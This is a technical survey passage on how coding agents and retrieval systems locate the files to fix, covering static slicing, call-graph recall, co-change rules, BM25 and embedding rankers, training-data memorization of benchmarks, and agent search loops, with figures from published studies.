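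These partial slices are still useful hints. Seddik and colleagues tested their tools on SWE-bench Lite with an agent running an open 32-billion-parameter model. The agent's first-ranked function was correct in about 50% of cases with graph navigation alone and about 57% with slicing added. They also tested a slicing command that always returned nothing, to check whether the gain came from merely offering another tool. They attribute the gain to the data-flow links themselves. The model is far weaker than current frontier models, which may need this help less.

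### How large the sets become

A full static slice of a real program is large. In *An empirical study of static program slice size*, Binkley, Gold and Harman (2007) computed every slice of 43 programs of up to 136,000 lines. With their most precise slicer, the average slice contained just under a third of the program. Slices made of whole functions were 33% larger than slices made of statements, which works out to about 44% of the program. Slices made of whole files would be larger still, because one relevant statement is enough to include a file.

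When a slicer follows a call into a helper function, it should return only to that call. If it returns to every place that calls the helper, it picks up unrelated code, as the two-hop search did through utils. In the same study, ignoring the calling context in this way made slices 50% larger.

Slice size varies widely between programs. Gallagher and Binkley, in *Stop-List Slicing*, computed over 600,000 slices of C programs and found that the average slice contained 40% of the program. This is somewhat above the other study's average, perhaps because the slicer settings differed. The average slice contained 9% of a small text-replacement tool and 80% of a program that plays Go. Program length doesn't explain the variation. The largest program, at 136,000 lines, averaged 32%, while the version-control system CVS, half as long, averaged 73%.

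Dependence clusters are one likely reason. A cluster is a group of statements that all depend on one another, directly or indirectly, so a slice that reaches one of them contains them all. A global variable that many functions read and write can create such a cluster. Circular imports can create clusters of files in the same way. If someone adds a line to utils that imports auth, perhaps to log the current user's name, then utils, auth and db all rely on one another. With that one import, following imports forward from invoice would give eight files instead of six, adding auth and db.

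Gallagher and Binkley propose a remedy similar to skipping utils. Their slicer ignores assignments to variables on a stop list, such as counters and temporary values, much as search engines ignore words like "the". When every variable was on the list, slices shrank by 34% on average. With a list that an engineer might choose, slices of one program shrank by 25%.

But the stop list can remove the bug from the slice. In one of the two researchers' examples, a program counts the words in a text and uses a flag to record whether the current character is inside a word. The stop list removes the assignments to that flag, which cuts the slice from 26 lines to 18. If one of those assignments were wrong, the count would be wrong too, and the shortened slice would omit the cause. That may be acceptable when a person is trying to understand a program, which is the use the researchers had in mind, but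 not when the slice limits what an agent can read.

These figures come from slices taken at every possible point in C programs. Bugs tend to show up in a program's output, which depends on much of what ran before, so a backward slice from a visible failure may well be larger than average.

One hop covers much less than a full slice, but it expands the one or two files of a typical fix to an average of 18 in Sepidband and colleagues' import graphs (579 in the worst case) and to about 12 in Kim and colleagues' call graphs. In repositories with some 3,000 non-test files, a set of 12 or 18 files excludes more than 99% of them. But both sets start from the files that the developers changed, which an agent doesn't know. If it starts from a wrong file, it gets a set of similar size that may not contain the fix.

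The number of functions grows in the same way. Sepidband and colleagues also collected the direct callers and callees of the changed code. When they searched only the changed files, they found an average of 6.5 functions, classes and other elements. Adding files one import hop away raised the average to 19, with a maximum of 1,391.

Their slices, in contrast, add few lines. An average fix changes 13.6 lines, and including both its forward and backward slices brings the total to only 20.2. An average full slice takes in a third of a program, but their lightweight analysis never leaves the changed file, so it misses most of the dependences that make full slices large.

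### Links that are missing from the graph

All these methods rely on links that a script can find in the source code, but programs can connect their parts in many ways that leave no such link.

One of them is reflection, where a program can assemble the name of a class or function as text and look it up while running. If the shop stored the name of each customer's discount rule in its database, the code would contain a lookup but no mention of the rule that runs. Callbacks have a similar effect. The email file might register a function to run whenever a customer pays, and the payment code would then call every registered function without naming any of them. With dependency injection, a framework creates objects according to a configuration file and passes them to the code that needs them, so neither side has to import the other.

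Other links cross into files that the parser doesn't read. JavaScript in a web page may call a Python function through a URL. When a build step generates source files from a schema, the graph either lacks those files or leads to them when the fix belongs in the schema. Many fixes change templates, database queries or settings files, which contain no imports.

Import graphs handle dynamic dispatch better than call graphs do. If `pricing` imports `discount` and then calls `rule.apply(order)`, a call graph may lack the edge from that call to the right function, but the import graph still connects the two files. The import graph may therefore be safer for limiting which files the agent uses, even though it is cruder. Both graphs miss plug-ins that the program loads by name.

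### How many calls static analysis finds

Researchers measure these gaps by running a program, recording which functions call which, and calculating the static graph's recall, which is the share of recorded calls that appear in the graph. This usually overestimates recall, because the runs exercise only part of the program and don't reveal missing calls in the rest.

*DyPyBench* (2024) compares calls recorded while Python projects ran with the output of PyCG, a static call-graph builder. On the 39 projects that both kinds of analysis could process, PyCG's graphs contained only 49% of the recorded calls. The other 11 of the benchmark's 50 projects had recorded calls but no static graph to compare.

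Java is easier to analyse, since its variables have declared types. *Tai-e* (2022), which introduces an analysis framework of that name, compares it with three others:

| Tool | Share of recorded methods found | Share of recorded calls found |
|---|---|---|
| Tai-e | 95.9% | 91.3% |
| Qilin | 90.5% | 83.5% |
| Spark | 81.3% | 73.2% |
| Doop | 78.1% | 68.4% |

The makers of the winning tool did the comparison. They say they can't fully explain its lead, but suspect it better handles reflection and code written in other languages. The best and worst tools differ so much that, even within one language, you can't judge how safe a static call graph is without knowing which tool built it.

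Android apps are harder to analyze because the operating system starts much of their code through callbacks. According to *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (2024), even tools that use class hierarchy analysis, which adds an edge for every call the class hierarchy allows, found only 21% to 67% of the methods that ran. More precise algorithms are meant to remove only impossible calls, but they often removed a significant part of the real code too.

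A call graph's recall also depends on how it is measured. *Automatic Root Cause Quantification for Missing Edges in JavaScript Call Graphs* (2022) distinguishes recall at each place where a call happens from recall of everything reachable from the program's entry points. In the shop's failing run, calls connect the files along seven import edges. If the graph lacks only the edge from invoice to pricing, it still has six of the seven, or 86% recall. But a search from invoice then reaches only four of the six files that ran, which leaves discount and one other file out of the candidate set.

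Long chains make this worse. If each call had an independent 49% chance of being in the graph, all the calls in a chain of three would be there about 12% of the time. At 91%, they would all be there about 75% of the time. These figures are rough, because real misses aren't independent and there is often more than one path to a function. Still, recall that is respectable for single calls can be inadequate for a bound that depends on following several.

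### Too many edges or too few

An analysis over-approximates when its graph contains every call that could happen, along with some that can't. Following all of those edges produces a set that contains the existing code the failure depended on, but also a lot of irrelevant code. An analysis under-approximates when it leaves out calls that do happen. The resulting set is smaller, but limiting an agent to it is unsafe because a missing edge may exclude the fault.

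Practical tools both include calls that never happen and miss calls that do, so a large graph can still be incomplete. PyCG's graphs have many more edges than the graphs recorded during test runs, partly because they cover code that the tests never ran, yet they lack half of the recorded calls. On FindBugs, a bug-finding program for Java, Tai-e's graph has about 107,000 edges, more than seven times the 14,075 recorded when the program ran. It contains nearly 99% of the recorded edges, but following its edges without a limit would rule out little code.

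Adding information from real runs can close much of the gap. *Heaps Don't Lie* (2019) describes HeapDL, which takes snapshots of the objects in a running Java program's memory and feeds them to the static analysis. The researchers built each test program's call graph with help from a run on a small input, then checked it against a run on a larger input. A graph built with Tamiflex, an earlier tool that records reflective calls, missed more than 20% of the calls in the larger run, while one built with HeapDL contained almost all of them.

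If a project's test suite runs, a team can record the calls made during the tests and add them to the static call graph. Passing tests are enough, so no one has to reproduce the bug first. The graph will still lack calls that static analysis misses and no test makes.

It also helps to know why an edge is missing, because one cause can account for many missing edges. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph* (2026) describes CGRizz, which looks for recorded calls that are missing from the static graph even though the calling function is present. In these cases, the analysis reached the function but failed to follow the call. A language-model agent proposes a cause, and CGRizz checks it by instrumenting the program, writing a test case that reproduces the gap, and inserting a warning into the analysis tool. A system that limits what a coding agent reads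 and changes could use such warnings to widen the limit where the analysis is known to lose calls, instead of treating the graph as complete.

### Change history and the effects of a change

Some files often need to change together even though no import or call connects them directly. A project's history can reveal them because developers repeatedly change them in the same commit. Suppose the shop's email file quotes the discount terms to customers. In the import graph, email is three hops from discount, through utils. But of ten past commits that changed discount, six also changed email, four changed pricing and one changed auth.

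A script can turn these counts into rules. The support of a pair of files is the number of commits that changed both, which is six for discount and email. A rule's confidence is the support divided by the number of commits that changed the starting file, so the rule from discount to email has a confidence of 0.6. Confidence depends on direction, so if email has changed in 30 commits, the rule from email to discount has a confidence of 0.2.

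The threshold then sets the balance between precision and recall. Suppose the next fix changes discount, and has to change email and pricing too:

| Minimum confidence | Files proposed alongside discount | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | email | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | email, pricing | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | email, pricing, auth | 0.67 | 1 |

For a fair test, the rules must come from older commits than the ones they are tested on. Otherwise, a rule could be tested on a commit that helped create it.

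Co-change rules complement a graph well because they can cover settings, templates and files in other languages, but they have different weaknesses. A new file has no history, and renaming a file may cut it off from its past. A commit that reformats the whole project links every file to every other, so a script should discard very large commits. History also has hubs, such as a changelog that developers update with every fix, and rules leading to a hub from any other file will have high confidence. Because the rules are based on where developers made changes, they are little help in finding a file that an agent must read but seldom has to change.

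Change-impact analysis identifies other code that a proposed change could affect, usually by taking a forward slice from the changed statement. If an agent changes the function in discount so that it returns a percentage instead of an amount, the change affects pricing and, through it, invoice and api. At least one of them must change as well, or the total will be wrong for a new reason.

Forward slices, like backward ones, can be too large to be useful. *Probabilistic Slicing for Predictive Impact Analysis* keeps the full slice but scores each statement by how likely the change is to affect it, so a developer can inspect the most likely effects first. Dynamic slicing instead removes statements from the slice, which can leave out relevant ones.

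When limiting edits, impact analysis has a practical advantage over methods that search for the fault, because it starts from a change the agent has already chosen and doesn't have to guess where to begin. A system could first allow edits only to discount, then also allow edits to pricing when the agent changes what the function returns.

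## Ranking files against the bug report

Many systems rank a project's code by how well it matches the bug report's text, because the report is available from the start. A graph search, by contrast, needs a starting file, and a coverage set needs a failing test. An indexer splits the repository into units, usually files, functions or short chunks. A scoring function compares each unit with the report, and the system keeps the k highest-scoring units.

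Zhou, Zhang and Lo introduced BugLocator, an influential early version, in *Where Should the Bugs Be Fixed?* (2012). It scores files by their textual similarity to the report and gives extra weight to files that developers changed to fix similar bugs. For 62.6% of the bugs in Eclipse 3.1, it ranked at least one of the files that needed fixing in the top ten, out of 12,863.

### How BM25 scores a file

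The usual baseline today is BM25, a formula that rewards shared words. Each word of the report adds to a file's score. It adds more if few other files contain it, if the file repeats it (with diminishing returns), and if the file is short. In symbols,

score(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) × f(t, d) × (k₁ + 1) / (f(t, d) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |d| / L))

IDF(t) = ln(1 + (N − n(t) + 0.5) / (n(t) + 0.5))

The sum runs over the words t of the report q. f(t, d) is the number of times t occurs in file d, |d| is the file's length, and L is the average file length. N is the number of files, and n(t) is the number that contain t. k₁ controls how quickly further repetitions of a word stop adding to the score, and b controls how much a file's length affects it. *Skip the Compressor* (Yang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses k₁ = 1.2 and b = 0.75 for chunks of code, and k₁ = 0.9 and b = 0.4 for whole files.

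Suppose a customer of the shop program writes that the invoice total is wrong when she uses a discount. With files of equal length and k₁ = 1.2, three of her words might give these scores:

| File | "invoice" | "total" | "discount" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| email | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4.97 |
| invoice | 6 | 5 | 0 | 3.69 |
| pricing | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2.98 |
| discount | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.57 |
| api | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.15 |
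| tax | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.89 |
| auth, db, rates, utils | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The email file ranks first because its messages to customers about their invoices use the words that customers use. The faulty file ranks fourth. A bound of k = 3 therefore has a recall of zero, while k = 4 has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.25, and still keeps the agent out of auth and db. The system cannot determine from the scores that it should stop at four.

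### Symptoms, causes and reports that name the file

BM25, which ranks files by the words they share with the report, can miss the faulty file because a report describes a symptom, and the code that causes the symptom often uses other words. Yang and colleagues give a real example from DVC, a version-control tool for data. The report was a shell script that ran `dvc add` and `dvc diff`, and the fix changed `repo/diff.py`. BM25 filled the available space with seven test files that used the same commands. In another project, users complained that some error messages lacked the f prefix that marks a formatted string in Python. BM25 returned the project's bug report templates, which are worded like bug reports.

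Some bug reports already name the faulty file. In *Potential Biases in Bug Localization* (2014), Kochhar, Tian and Lo used three Java projects to examine three suspected sources of bias: reports that do not describe bugs, reports that already state the location, and fixes that also touch files without a fault. Only the reports that state the location substantially changed the measured accuracy. A search for file names would be enough for those reports, so an average that includes them overstates how well a ranking works on the other reports.

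### Embeddings and rerankers

Dense retrieval tries to match text by meaning even when the words differ, so "price reduction" in a report can match "discount" in the code. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and is trained to give related texts vectors that point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the report's vector and the code's. The system can compute the code's vectors in advance.

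Most embedding models for code learned from short descriptions paired with the functions that implement them. Gangi Reddy, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *SweRank*, point out that bug reports are a different kind of query. An issue in SWE-bench averages 460 tokens, against 12 for a query in a common code-search dataset, and it describes a failure instead of a wanted function. They therefore trained on issues. They collected 67,341 pull requests from 3,387 Python repositories, leaving out those in SWE-bench, and paired each issue with every function its fix changed. To each pair they added up to 15 unchanged functions that closely resembled the issue. Training then minimizes

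loss = −log( exp(h · h⁺) / Σ exp(h · hⱼ) )

where h is the issue's vector and h⁺ is the changed function's. The sum covers h⁺, the lookalikes, and the functions belonging to other issues in the same training batch. The loss falls as the issue's vector moves towards the changed function and away from the rest.

The data filtering may limit the result. The researchers kept a pair only if an existing model ranked the changed function among the 20 most similar to the issue. This removes vague reports, but probably also many whose cause looks nothing like the symptom, where a better ranker is most needed.

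An embedding model never sees the report and the code together. A reranker does. It is a language model that reads the report alongside a handful of candidates and puts them in order, which is too slow for a whole repository but feasible for the top of a list. In Yang and colleagues' set-up, SweRank's reranker takes the best 100 functions and works upwards from the bottom in overlapping groups of ten, so a good candidate can climb all the way. Gangi Reddy and colleagues report how often the right file reaches the top of the list on SWE-bench Lite:

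| Method | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 38.7% | 51.8% | 61.7% |
| CodeRankEmbed, an embedding model for code search | 52.6% | 77.7% | 84.7% |
| SweRank's larger embedding model | 72.6% | 91.2% | 94.2% |
| The same with SweRank's larger reranker | 83.2% | 94.9% | 96.0% |

### Choosing k

Every fix in SWE-bench Lite changes a single file, so these percentages are also the share of tasks in which an agent limited to that many files could still make the developers' fix. A limit of five files, which allows that fix in 96% of tasks, looks excellent.

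It looks worse on more varied fixes. Yang and colleagues ran SweRank's smaller models on 300 recent issues whose fixes change 1.86 existing files on average:

| Files kept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| about 12 | 0.16 | 0.72 |

SweRank's first choice is right about as often as on SWE-bench Lite, where the smaller reranker scored 78%, but it often misses the other files in the fix. Returning twelve files instead of two adds only ten points of recall and still leaves out more than a quarter of the changed files. SweRank cannot return some of these files however long the list is, because it ranks only functions in non-test Python files, while fixes also change things like changelogs. If such a ranking were used to limit which files an agent can edit, those files would need a separate rule.

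When the system passes the model snippets instead of letting it open files, higher file recall can even lower the share of tasks the model resolves. Adkins and Trapaidze (2026), in *The Recall Trap*, gave models 12 snippets per task from SWE-bench Verified and no tools. With at most one snippet per file, the snippets came from about 12 files, and 87.8% of the selections included a file that the fix changed. Without that limit, the snippets came from about five files, and 80.6% of the selections included such a file. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol resolved 39.2% of tasks with the wider selection and 46.8% with the narrower one, which showed more of each file. The effect reversed when BM25 ranked the snippets, and it disappeared when an agent could read files freely. File recall is therefore still the measure to use when the ranking limits which files an agent can open, since the agent can read the rest of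 any file it is allowed to open.

### Queries from other stages of the work

Bug reports are only one kind of clue for finding relevant files. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) contains 427 queries built from the development records of 25 repositories, with the exact paths of the target files removed.

| What the query contains | What the ranker should find | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| A description of a code change | Related tests | 106 |
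| A review comment and the file it concerns | Other files needed to deal with the comment | 80 |
| The output of a failing test | Source files with the root cause | 101 |
| An edit and its purpose | Other files the edit affects | 58 |
| An issue that no file in the repository answers | Nothing | 82 |

They measure recall among the top 5, 10 and 20 files, and the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the first relevant file. A third metric, budgeted context yield, packs the files in rank order into a fixed number of tokens and counts the share of relevant files that at least partly fit. On the 345 queries that have an answer, four of the methods scored as follows:

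| Method | Recall in top 20 | Mean reciprocal rank | Yield at 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.70 | 0.234 | 0.373 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 0.63 | 0.238 | 0.341 |
| RepoMap | 0.63 | 0.216 | 0.379 |
| BM25 | 0.45 | 0.152 | 0.205 |

RepoMap ranks files without embeddings, using their paths, the names they define and the references between them. Even with the best of these methods, limiting the agent to 20 files would leave out 30% of the relevant files on average. In Zhang and colleagues' SWE-Explore, BM25 finds 8% of the core files, while agents find about 65%. Qin and Xie logged an agent's search for 287 queries, and in 27% to 35% of them the agent never touched a relevant file.

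The best method depends on the query. When the query was the output of a failing test, RepoMap ranked 84% of the root-cause files in its top 20, compared with 51% for the smaller Qwen model and 49% for BM25. Such output tends to name tests and helper functions, so an embedding model ranks files that resemble those names highly, while RepoMap follows references from the test to the code it exercises. Qin and Xie also merged the rankings of RepoMap and the larger Qwen model, scoring each file by the sum of 1 / (60 + its rank) over the two lists. This raised recall on these queries to 88%, higher than either method alone, which is a good reason to build a bound from both text and structure.

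A ranker always has a top file, even for the 82 queries without an answer. In 50 of these, the maintainers had traced a real issue to a dependency, an outside service or a user's mistake. The other 32 pair an issue with the wrong repository. Qin and Xie therefore let the ranker return nothing when its best score fell below a threshold, which they set using other repositories. They counted returning nothing as a success on the 82 queries, and a relevant file in the top 20 as a success on the rest.

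Returning no files when the top score fell below a threshold raised a simple word-matching ranker's success from 46.1% to 49.6% on the full set. But that set included 32 wrong-repository pairs, which are easy to spot, and the ranker rejected all of them. Without those pairs, the threshold lowered its success from 49.9% to 29.4%. BM25 fell from 46.3% to 22.0%, because it correctly returned nothing for 98% of the unanswerable issues but returned files for only 19% of the answerable ones. The top score is therefore a poor sign of whether a candidate set contains the answer. If the bug is in a dependency, the agent would get a plausible list of files and might well patch around the problem in one of them.

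### Letting the model pick whole files

A language model can also choose files from their paths alone. Some systems give it a shortlist first. According to *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, SWE-Fixer retrieves files with BM25 and has a model pick the defective ones. Yang and colleagues' selector, CQ2-CARE, takes the project's file paths that share the most words with the issue, up to half the full list or 16,000 tokens, whichever is smaller, and shows them to the model in alphabetical order. The model makes two independent lists of the files that must change, and CQ2-CARE keeps the files that appear on both, except tests and documentation.

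The model then reads those files and may request up to four searches, such as one for a function's callers. The selector adds short excerpts from at most eight other files. With GPT-5.6, the final context held 1.7 whole files on average and excerpts from six more.

To test this, the researchers drew 300 Python issues from the SWE-rebench leaderboard, one per repository, all created between January 2025 and May 2026. The model received the issue and one context and wrote one patch without tools, so it could not read anything else. For each issue, the competing methods could use at most as many tokens as the selector's context. That context averaged 13,800 tokens with GPT-5.6 and 27,100 with Claude Opus 5, which picks more files.

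Four of the competing methods were retrievers, which ranked chunks, functions or whole files and added them until the budget ran out. Another four were compressors, which started with a larger context built from a single answer to the same question and deleted the parts that a small model scored as least useful. For reference, the model was also tested with the files the developers had changed and with no code.

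| Context | Share of changed files shown (GPT-5.6) | Resolved, GPT-5.6 | Resolved, Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files the developers changed | 97.0% | 49.3% | 46.3% |
| CQ2-CARE | 79.0% | 43.7% | 46.7% |
| SweRank, whole functions | 71.7% | 43.0% | 45.0% |
| SWE-Pruner, deletes lines | 77.4% | 41.7% | 39.3% |
| LongCodeZip, deletes functions and blocks | 72.2% | 37.3% | 36.0% |
| LongLLMLingua, deletes passages and tokens | 63.7% | 35.0% | 29.0% |
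| BM25, whole files | 49.8% | 34.3% | 34.0% |
| LLMLingua-2, deletes tokens | 78.3% | 30.0% | 40.3% |
| BM25, chunks | 58.3% | 29.0% | 34.0% |
| Embeddings, chunks | 57.9% | 22.7% | 33.7% |
| No code | 0% | 8.7% | 13.0% |

The retrievers that were not trained on issues mostly failed by missing files. With GPT-5.6's budgets, BM25 on chunks included none of the files that needed editing in 26.2% of issues, embeddings in 27.5% and BM25 on whole files in 29.2%. The selector missed them all in 3.4%. The compressors kept more of the right files but damaged their text. A patch has to quote the lines it replaces, and only 70.7% of GPT-5.6's patches could be applied with LLMLingua-2, against 98.0% with the selector. Deleting a fifth of the tokens in every line of the selector's contexts lowered the resolve rate by 9.7 points.

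The selector's lead over SweRank is small enough to be chance, so the experiment does not show that a model reading paths beats a ranker trained on issues. Agreement between two answers also matters little, since a single answer cut to the same number of files resolved about as many issues. The file budget came from the selector's own output, so the main comparison tests every other method at the size that suits the selector, although the methods ranked in the same order at other sizes in a smaller test with GPT-5.6.

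The chosen files work less well as a candidate set, since those that both answers name have a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.63. Taking every file that any of five answers names gives 2.5 files and raises recall only to 0.69. A model apparently tends to overlook the same files each time, so asking again does little to widen the set. Limiting edits to these files would exclude part of the developers' patch in many tasks. The agent may still pass the tests, as the small gap to the first row of the table indicates, but a wider selection helped. GPT-5.6 resolved 47.7% of issues when shown the files that either of two answers named, four percentage points more than when shown only those that both named, using about 2,300 more tokens.

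### File paths the model already knows

A model may also name the right file because it has seen the project during training. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) gave models only the name of a repository and the text of an issue, and asked for the path of one file to change. An answer counted only if it exactly matched a file in the reference patch. The best accuracy was 76% on SWE-bench Verified, where the repositories average about 760 Python files. BM25, which searches the whole repository, ranks the right file first in only 39% of SWE-bench Lite tasks.

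Some of this is legitimate inference. A scikit-learn bug report that imports the linear_model package reveals much of the path, so Liang and colleagues also computed accuracy without the reports that contain paths or import statements. To test for memorization, they collected 245 tasks from seven popular projects outside SWE-bench, including NumPy, pandas and PyTorch. The best accuracy on these tasks was 53%. The 23-point gap suggests memorization, although the two sets of tasks may also differ in difficulty. The models' training data surely included NumPy and pandas as well, so even 53% may be too high for a company's private code.

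In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on full agents by disguising the benchmark. They renamed paths, classes and functions consistently, so that a class called QuerySet might appear as LedgerSuite, and translated the agent's commands back to the original names. They also reworded the issues and reordered and rewrote some of the code without changing what it did. The share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that four models resolved fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and of the individual changes, renaming lowered it the most. The agents also took more actions, and 82% to 84% of the additional ones went into exploring the repository.

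The same disguise did not lower the resolve rate on issues that appeared after the models' release, so it had not simply made the tasks harder. The agents still needed more actions, perhaps because they also know the older parts of those projects, or because the original names are more helpful even to someone who has never seen the code.

Localization scores on famous repositories are likely to be too high for unfamiliar code, especially when a language model chooses the files, because it may have been trained on those repositories. BM25 isn't trained, so its scores don't have this problem. SweRank's training data left out the benchmark's repositories, but its reranker started from a general language model that may have been trained on them. Before limiting an agent to the top k files in a ranking, a team could test the ranking on its own past bug reports, using the repository as it stood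 before each fix, and count how often those k files include every file the fix changed.

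## How coding agents find the code to change

Most coding agents start without a coverage record, a dependency graph or a ranking of files. They search the repository themselves, using each result to decide where to look next. Agent designs differ in how much code the model reads during this search and in whether the same model writes the fix.

### The search loop

An agent's prompt usually sets the order in which it works. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025) uses a prompt modelled on that of OpenHands, a general-purpose agent. The agent restates the issue and picks out error messages, stack traces and the names of methods and files. It gets the tests running, then searches for those terms with grep, a command that prints every line containing a given string. It proposes files that could hold the fix and picks the most likely location. Then it writes a script that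 reproduces the bug before making a small edit.

Real runs are messier. *CodeGrep* (2026) lists what an agent did on one Django task, whose issue mentions oauth2, the name of some software outside Django:

| Actions | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Thought about the issue and made a plan |
| 4–9 | Searched for "oauth2" six times |
| 10 | Rewrote the plan |
| 11–14 | Searched for "AddField", Django's operation for adding a database column |
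| 15–18 | Opened a test file, searched it for line numbers and read around line 627 |
| 19–20 | Considered changing the operation |
| 21 | Opened the file operations/fields.py |

Coding agents usually search for a term, open a file and follow a name in it to the next file. One agent that worked this way started with an unhelpful search term and still hadn't resolved the task after 74 actions.

In a second run, the same agent received hints from CodeGrep, a separately trained search model. In its sixth action, it opened related.py, which defines the fields that link database tables. It then searched once for the class OneToOneField, edited an initialization method and resolved the task in 15 actions. It skipped the reproduction script, and the only check listed was a reasoning step. CodeGrep's developers chose this example, so it shows how a search can go wrong but not how much work hints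 usually save.

### What ends the search

In mini-SWE-agent, a minimal agent that works entirely through a shell, the model ends the run by issuing a fixed command. *Lita* (2025) reproduces the instructions, which allow one action per reply and no further work after that command. Otherwise, a run normally ends when it reaches a limit on cost or steps, according to Gulati's *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025). If a reply has the wrong format or a command takes too long, the agent adds an error message to the conversation and continues. ARISE, the graph toolset described earlier, runs in a similar loop. It stops when the model gives an answer, or after 40 turns, when the program requires one.

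None of these conditions tests whether the agent has found the right file. The model decides when to stop searching, unless it runs out of turns or money first. A reproduction script can correct that decision, but the model also writes the script.

The model can also choose the same wrong file on every attempt. *PhoenixRepair* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Django task on which an agent made five parallel attempts, all of which tried to fix the wrong file, forms/array.py. When the researchers confined the agent to the correct location, it produced a working patch. Limiting edits to the file that all five runs chose would have guaranteed failure.

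One system asks the model for five locations one after another, showing it its earlier answers each time so that it has to consider alternatives. If more than four distinct locations result, the system treats the bug as hard to locate and adds two candidates from a graph-based search. Because the system uses disagreement among the answers to decide whether to keep searching, it can't detect when the model keeps returning to the same wrong location despite seeing its earlier answers.

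### What each design shows the model

| Design | Examples | What enters the model's input |
|---|---|---|
| Shell search | mini-SWE-agent, Claude Code, Codex | Matching lines, files or parts of files, and other command output |
| Fixed stages | Agentless | File paths, then outlines of a few files, then selected code |
| Graph tools | LocAgent, CoSIL, OrcaLoca, ARISE | Names, the links between them, and source code on request |
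| Separate search | CuraLoc, A²Agent, CodeGrep | For the model that writes the fix, a short list of locations |

When an agent searches through the shell, the model receives whatever its commands print. Claude Code also has dedicated tools for reading, editing and searching files. In mini-SWE-agent, each step adds to the messages that the model receives at the next step, according to the project's page on the Python Package Index. An irrelevant file opened early therefore stays in the model's input for the rest of the run. A version of the prompt in *Socratic-SWE* (2026) includes an instruction to modify only the source files that the task needs and to leave the tests alone, but the shell still gives the agent access to the whole repository.

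Agentless, an influential system from 2024, follows a fixed sequence of steps instead of letting the model direct the search. The model first picks files from a list of paths. It then picks classes and functions from outlines of those files, and finally reads the selected code and picks the places to edit. This keeps the input small. However, a file left out at the first stage stays unavailable at every later one, as Jarmak (2026) notes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*. This is how Agentless failed on the Django check described earlier.

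### Tools for following a graph

Graph tools leave the choice of route to the model but give it larger steps than opening one file after another. LocAgent, which Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *LocAgent*, represents a Python repository as a graph of directories, files, classes and functions. Its links show what contains, imports, calls or inherits from what. The model has three tools:

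- SearchEntity takes keywords and returns matching files, classes or functions, with a folded view, a preview or the full code.
- TraverseGraph takes a starting point, a direction, a number of hops and the kinds of link to follow, and returns the part of the graph it reaches, laid out as a tree.
- RetrieveEntity returns the complete code of chosen items.

The model is prompted to extract keywords from the issue, match them to code, work out the chain of events from the fault to the failure, and rank the places to edit. In the shop program, the model might search for "invoice total", then follow calls two hops forward from the function it finds. The result would list the functions in pricing and discount without their code, and the model could then retrieve the code for only the one in discount. An agent in a shell might have read all three files to find that function.

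OrcaLoca adds a queue that orders searches by priority, and removes code from the model's input according to its distance from the suspected fault. It produces short lists of files. In Seddik and colleagues' tests on SWE-bench Lite, the file OrcaLoca ranked first was part of the fix in 61% of tasks, and at least one of its top three was in 64%. A short list saves an agent time when it is right, but it is a poor limit on what the agent can read or change, because in the other 36% of tasks the top three included no file from the fix. CoSIL, which also has a language model search a graph of the repository, returned longer lists in a different test. On SWE-bench Verified, using a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, it found 84% of the changed files on average, at a precision of 19%.

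ARISE lets the model trace data flow by specifying a file, a line, a variable and a direction. The tool returns a slice, which lists the statements that set or use that variable, with their line numbers and roles. Seddik and colleagues blame many of the remaining failures on slices being limited to a single function. The agent had chosen the wrong file in 45% of the tasks it failed with the slicing tool.

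With all of ARISE's tools and the 32-billion-parameter model, SWE-agent resolved 22.0% of SWE-bench Lite tasks instead of 17.3%, using about 10% more tokens. With a newer Qwen model, the rate went from 33.3% to 34.0%, a difference of two tasks. Even then, agents with ARISE produced 81% fewer patches that changed several files. This brought their edits much closer in scope to the developers' fixes, which all change a single file in this benchmark.

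Graph tools can also make an agent perform worse if it already has good tools. AutoCodeRover resolved 36.3% of the tasks with its own tools, which search by class and method. It resolved 3.6% when ARISE replaced those tools, and 32.0% after the researchers adapted how it called ARISE.

### Separate search systems

A coding agent can leave the search to a second system, which coding products call a subagent, instead of searching and editing in one conversation. The subagent may read a lot, but it returns only locations, so material from its failed searches never enters the input of the model that writes the fix. This reduces what the editing model reads, but not necessarily the total that both models read. Keeping a password file out of every model's input also requires limiting what the subagent can read.

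*CuraLoc* (Warrier, Sankaran and White, 2026) replaces the open-ended search with three decisions by a model. In the first, the model is given an outline of the repository and proposes files for any of three reasons: the file defines the behaviour, it runs on the failing path, or a correction belongs there. The system ranks the files by how many of these reasons the model gave for each, and keeps up to 15.

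For the second decision, the model sees short descriptions of the functions and classes in the top ten files, typically more than 300 in total, but no function bodies. It picks about seven starting points and says what to fetch for each, such as callers, called functions or other methods of the same class. For example, if a library rejects a valid input, the function that checks the input may have the wrong rule, and the model can request its callers to find out what the rule should be. If an earlier function may have passed on a wrong value instead, the model can request the functions it calls to find out where that value came from. A program then fetches the code, 22 to 25 pieces in the median task. For the third decision, the model reads these pieces and ranks up to ten places to edit.

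The choice of functions and classes within files matters a lot. When researchers replaced it with a simple rule that took the same number in file order, the share of SWE-bench Lite tasks with the correct first answer fell from 67% to 42%.

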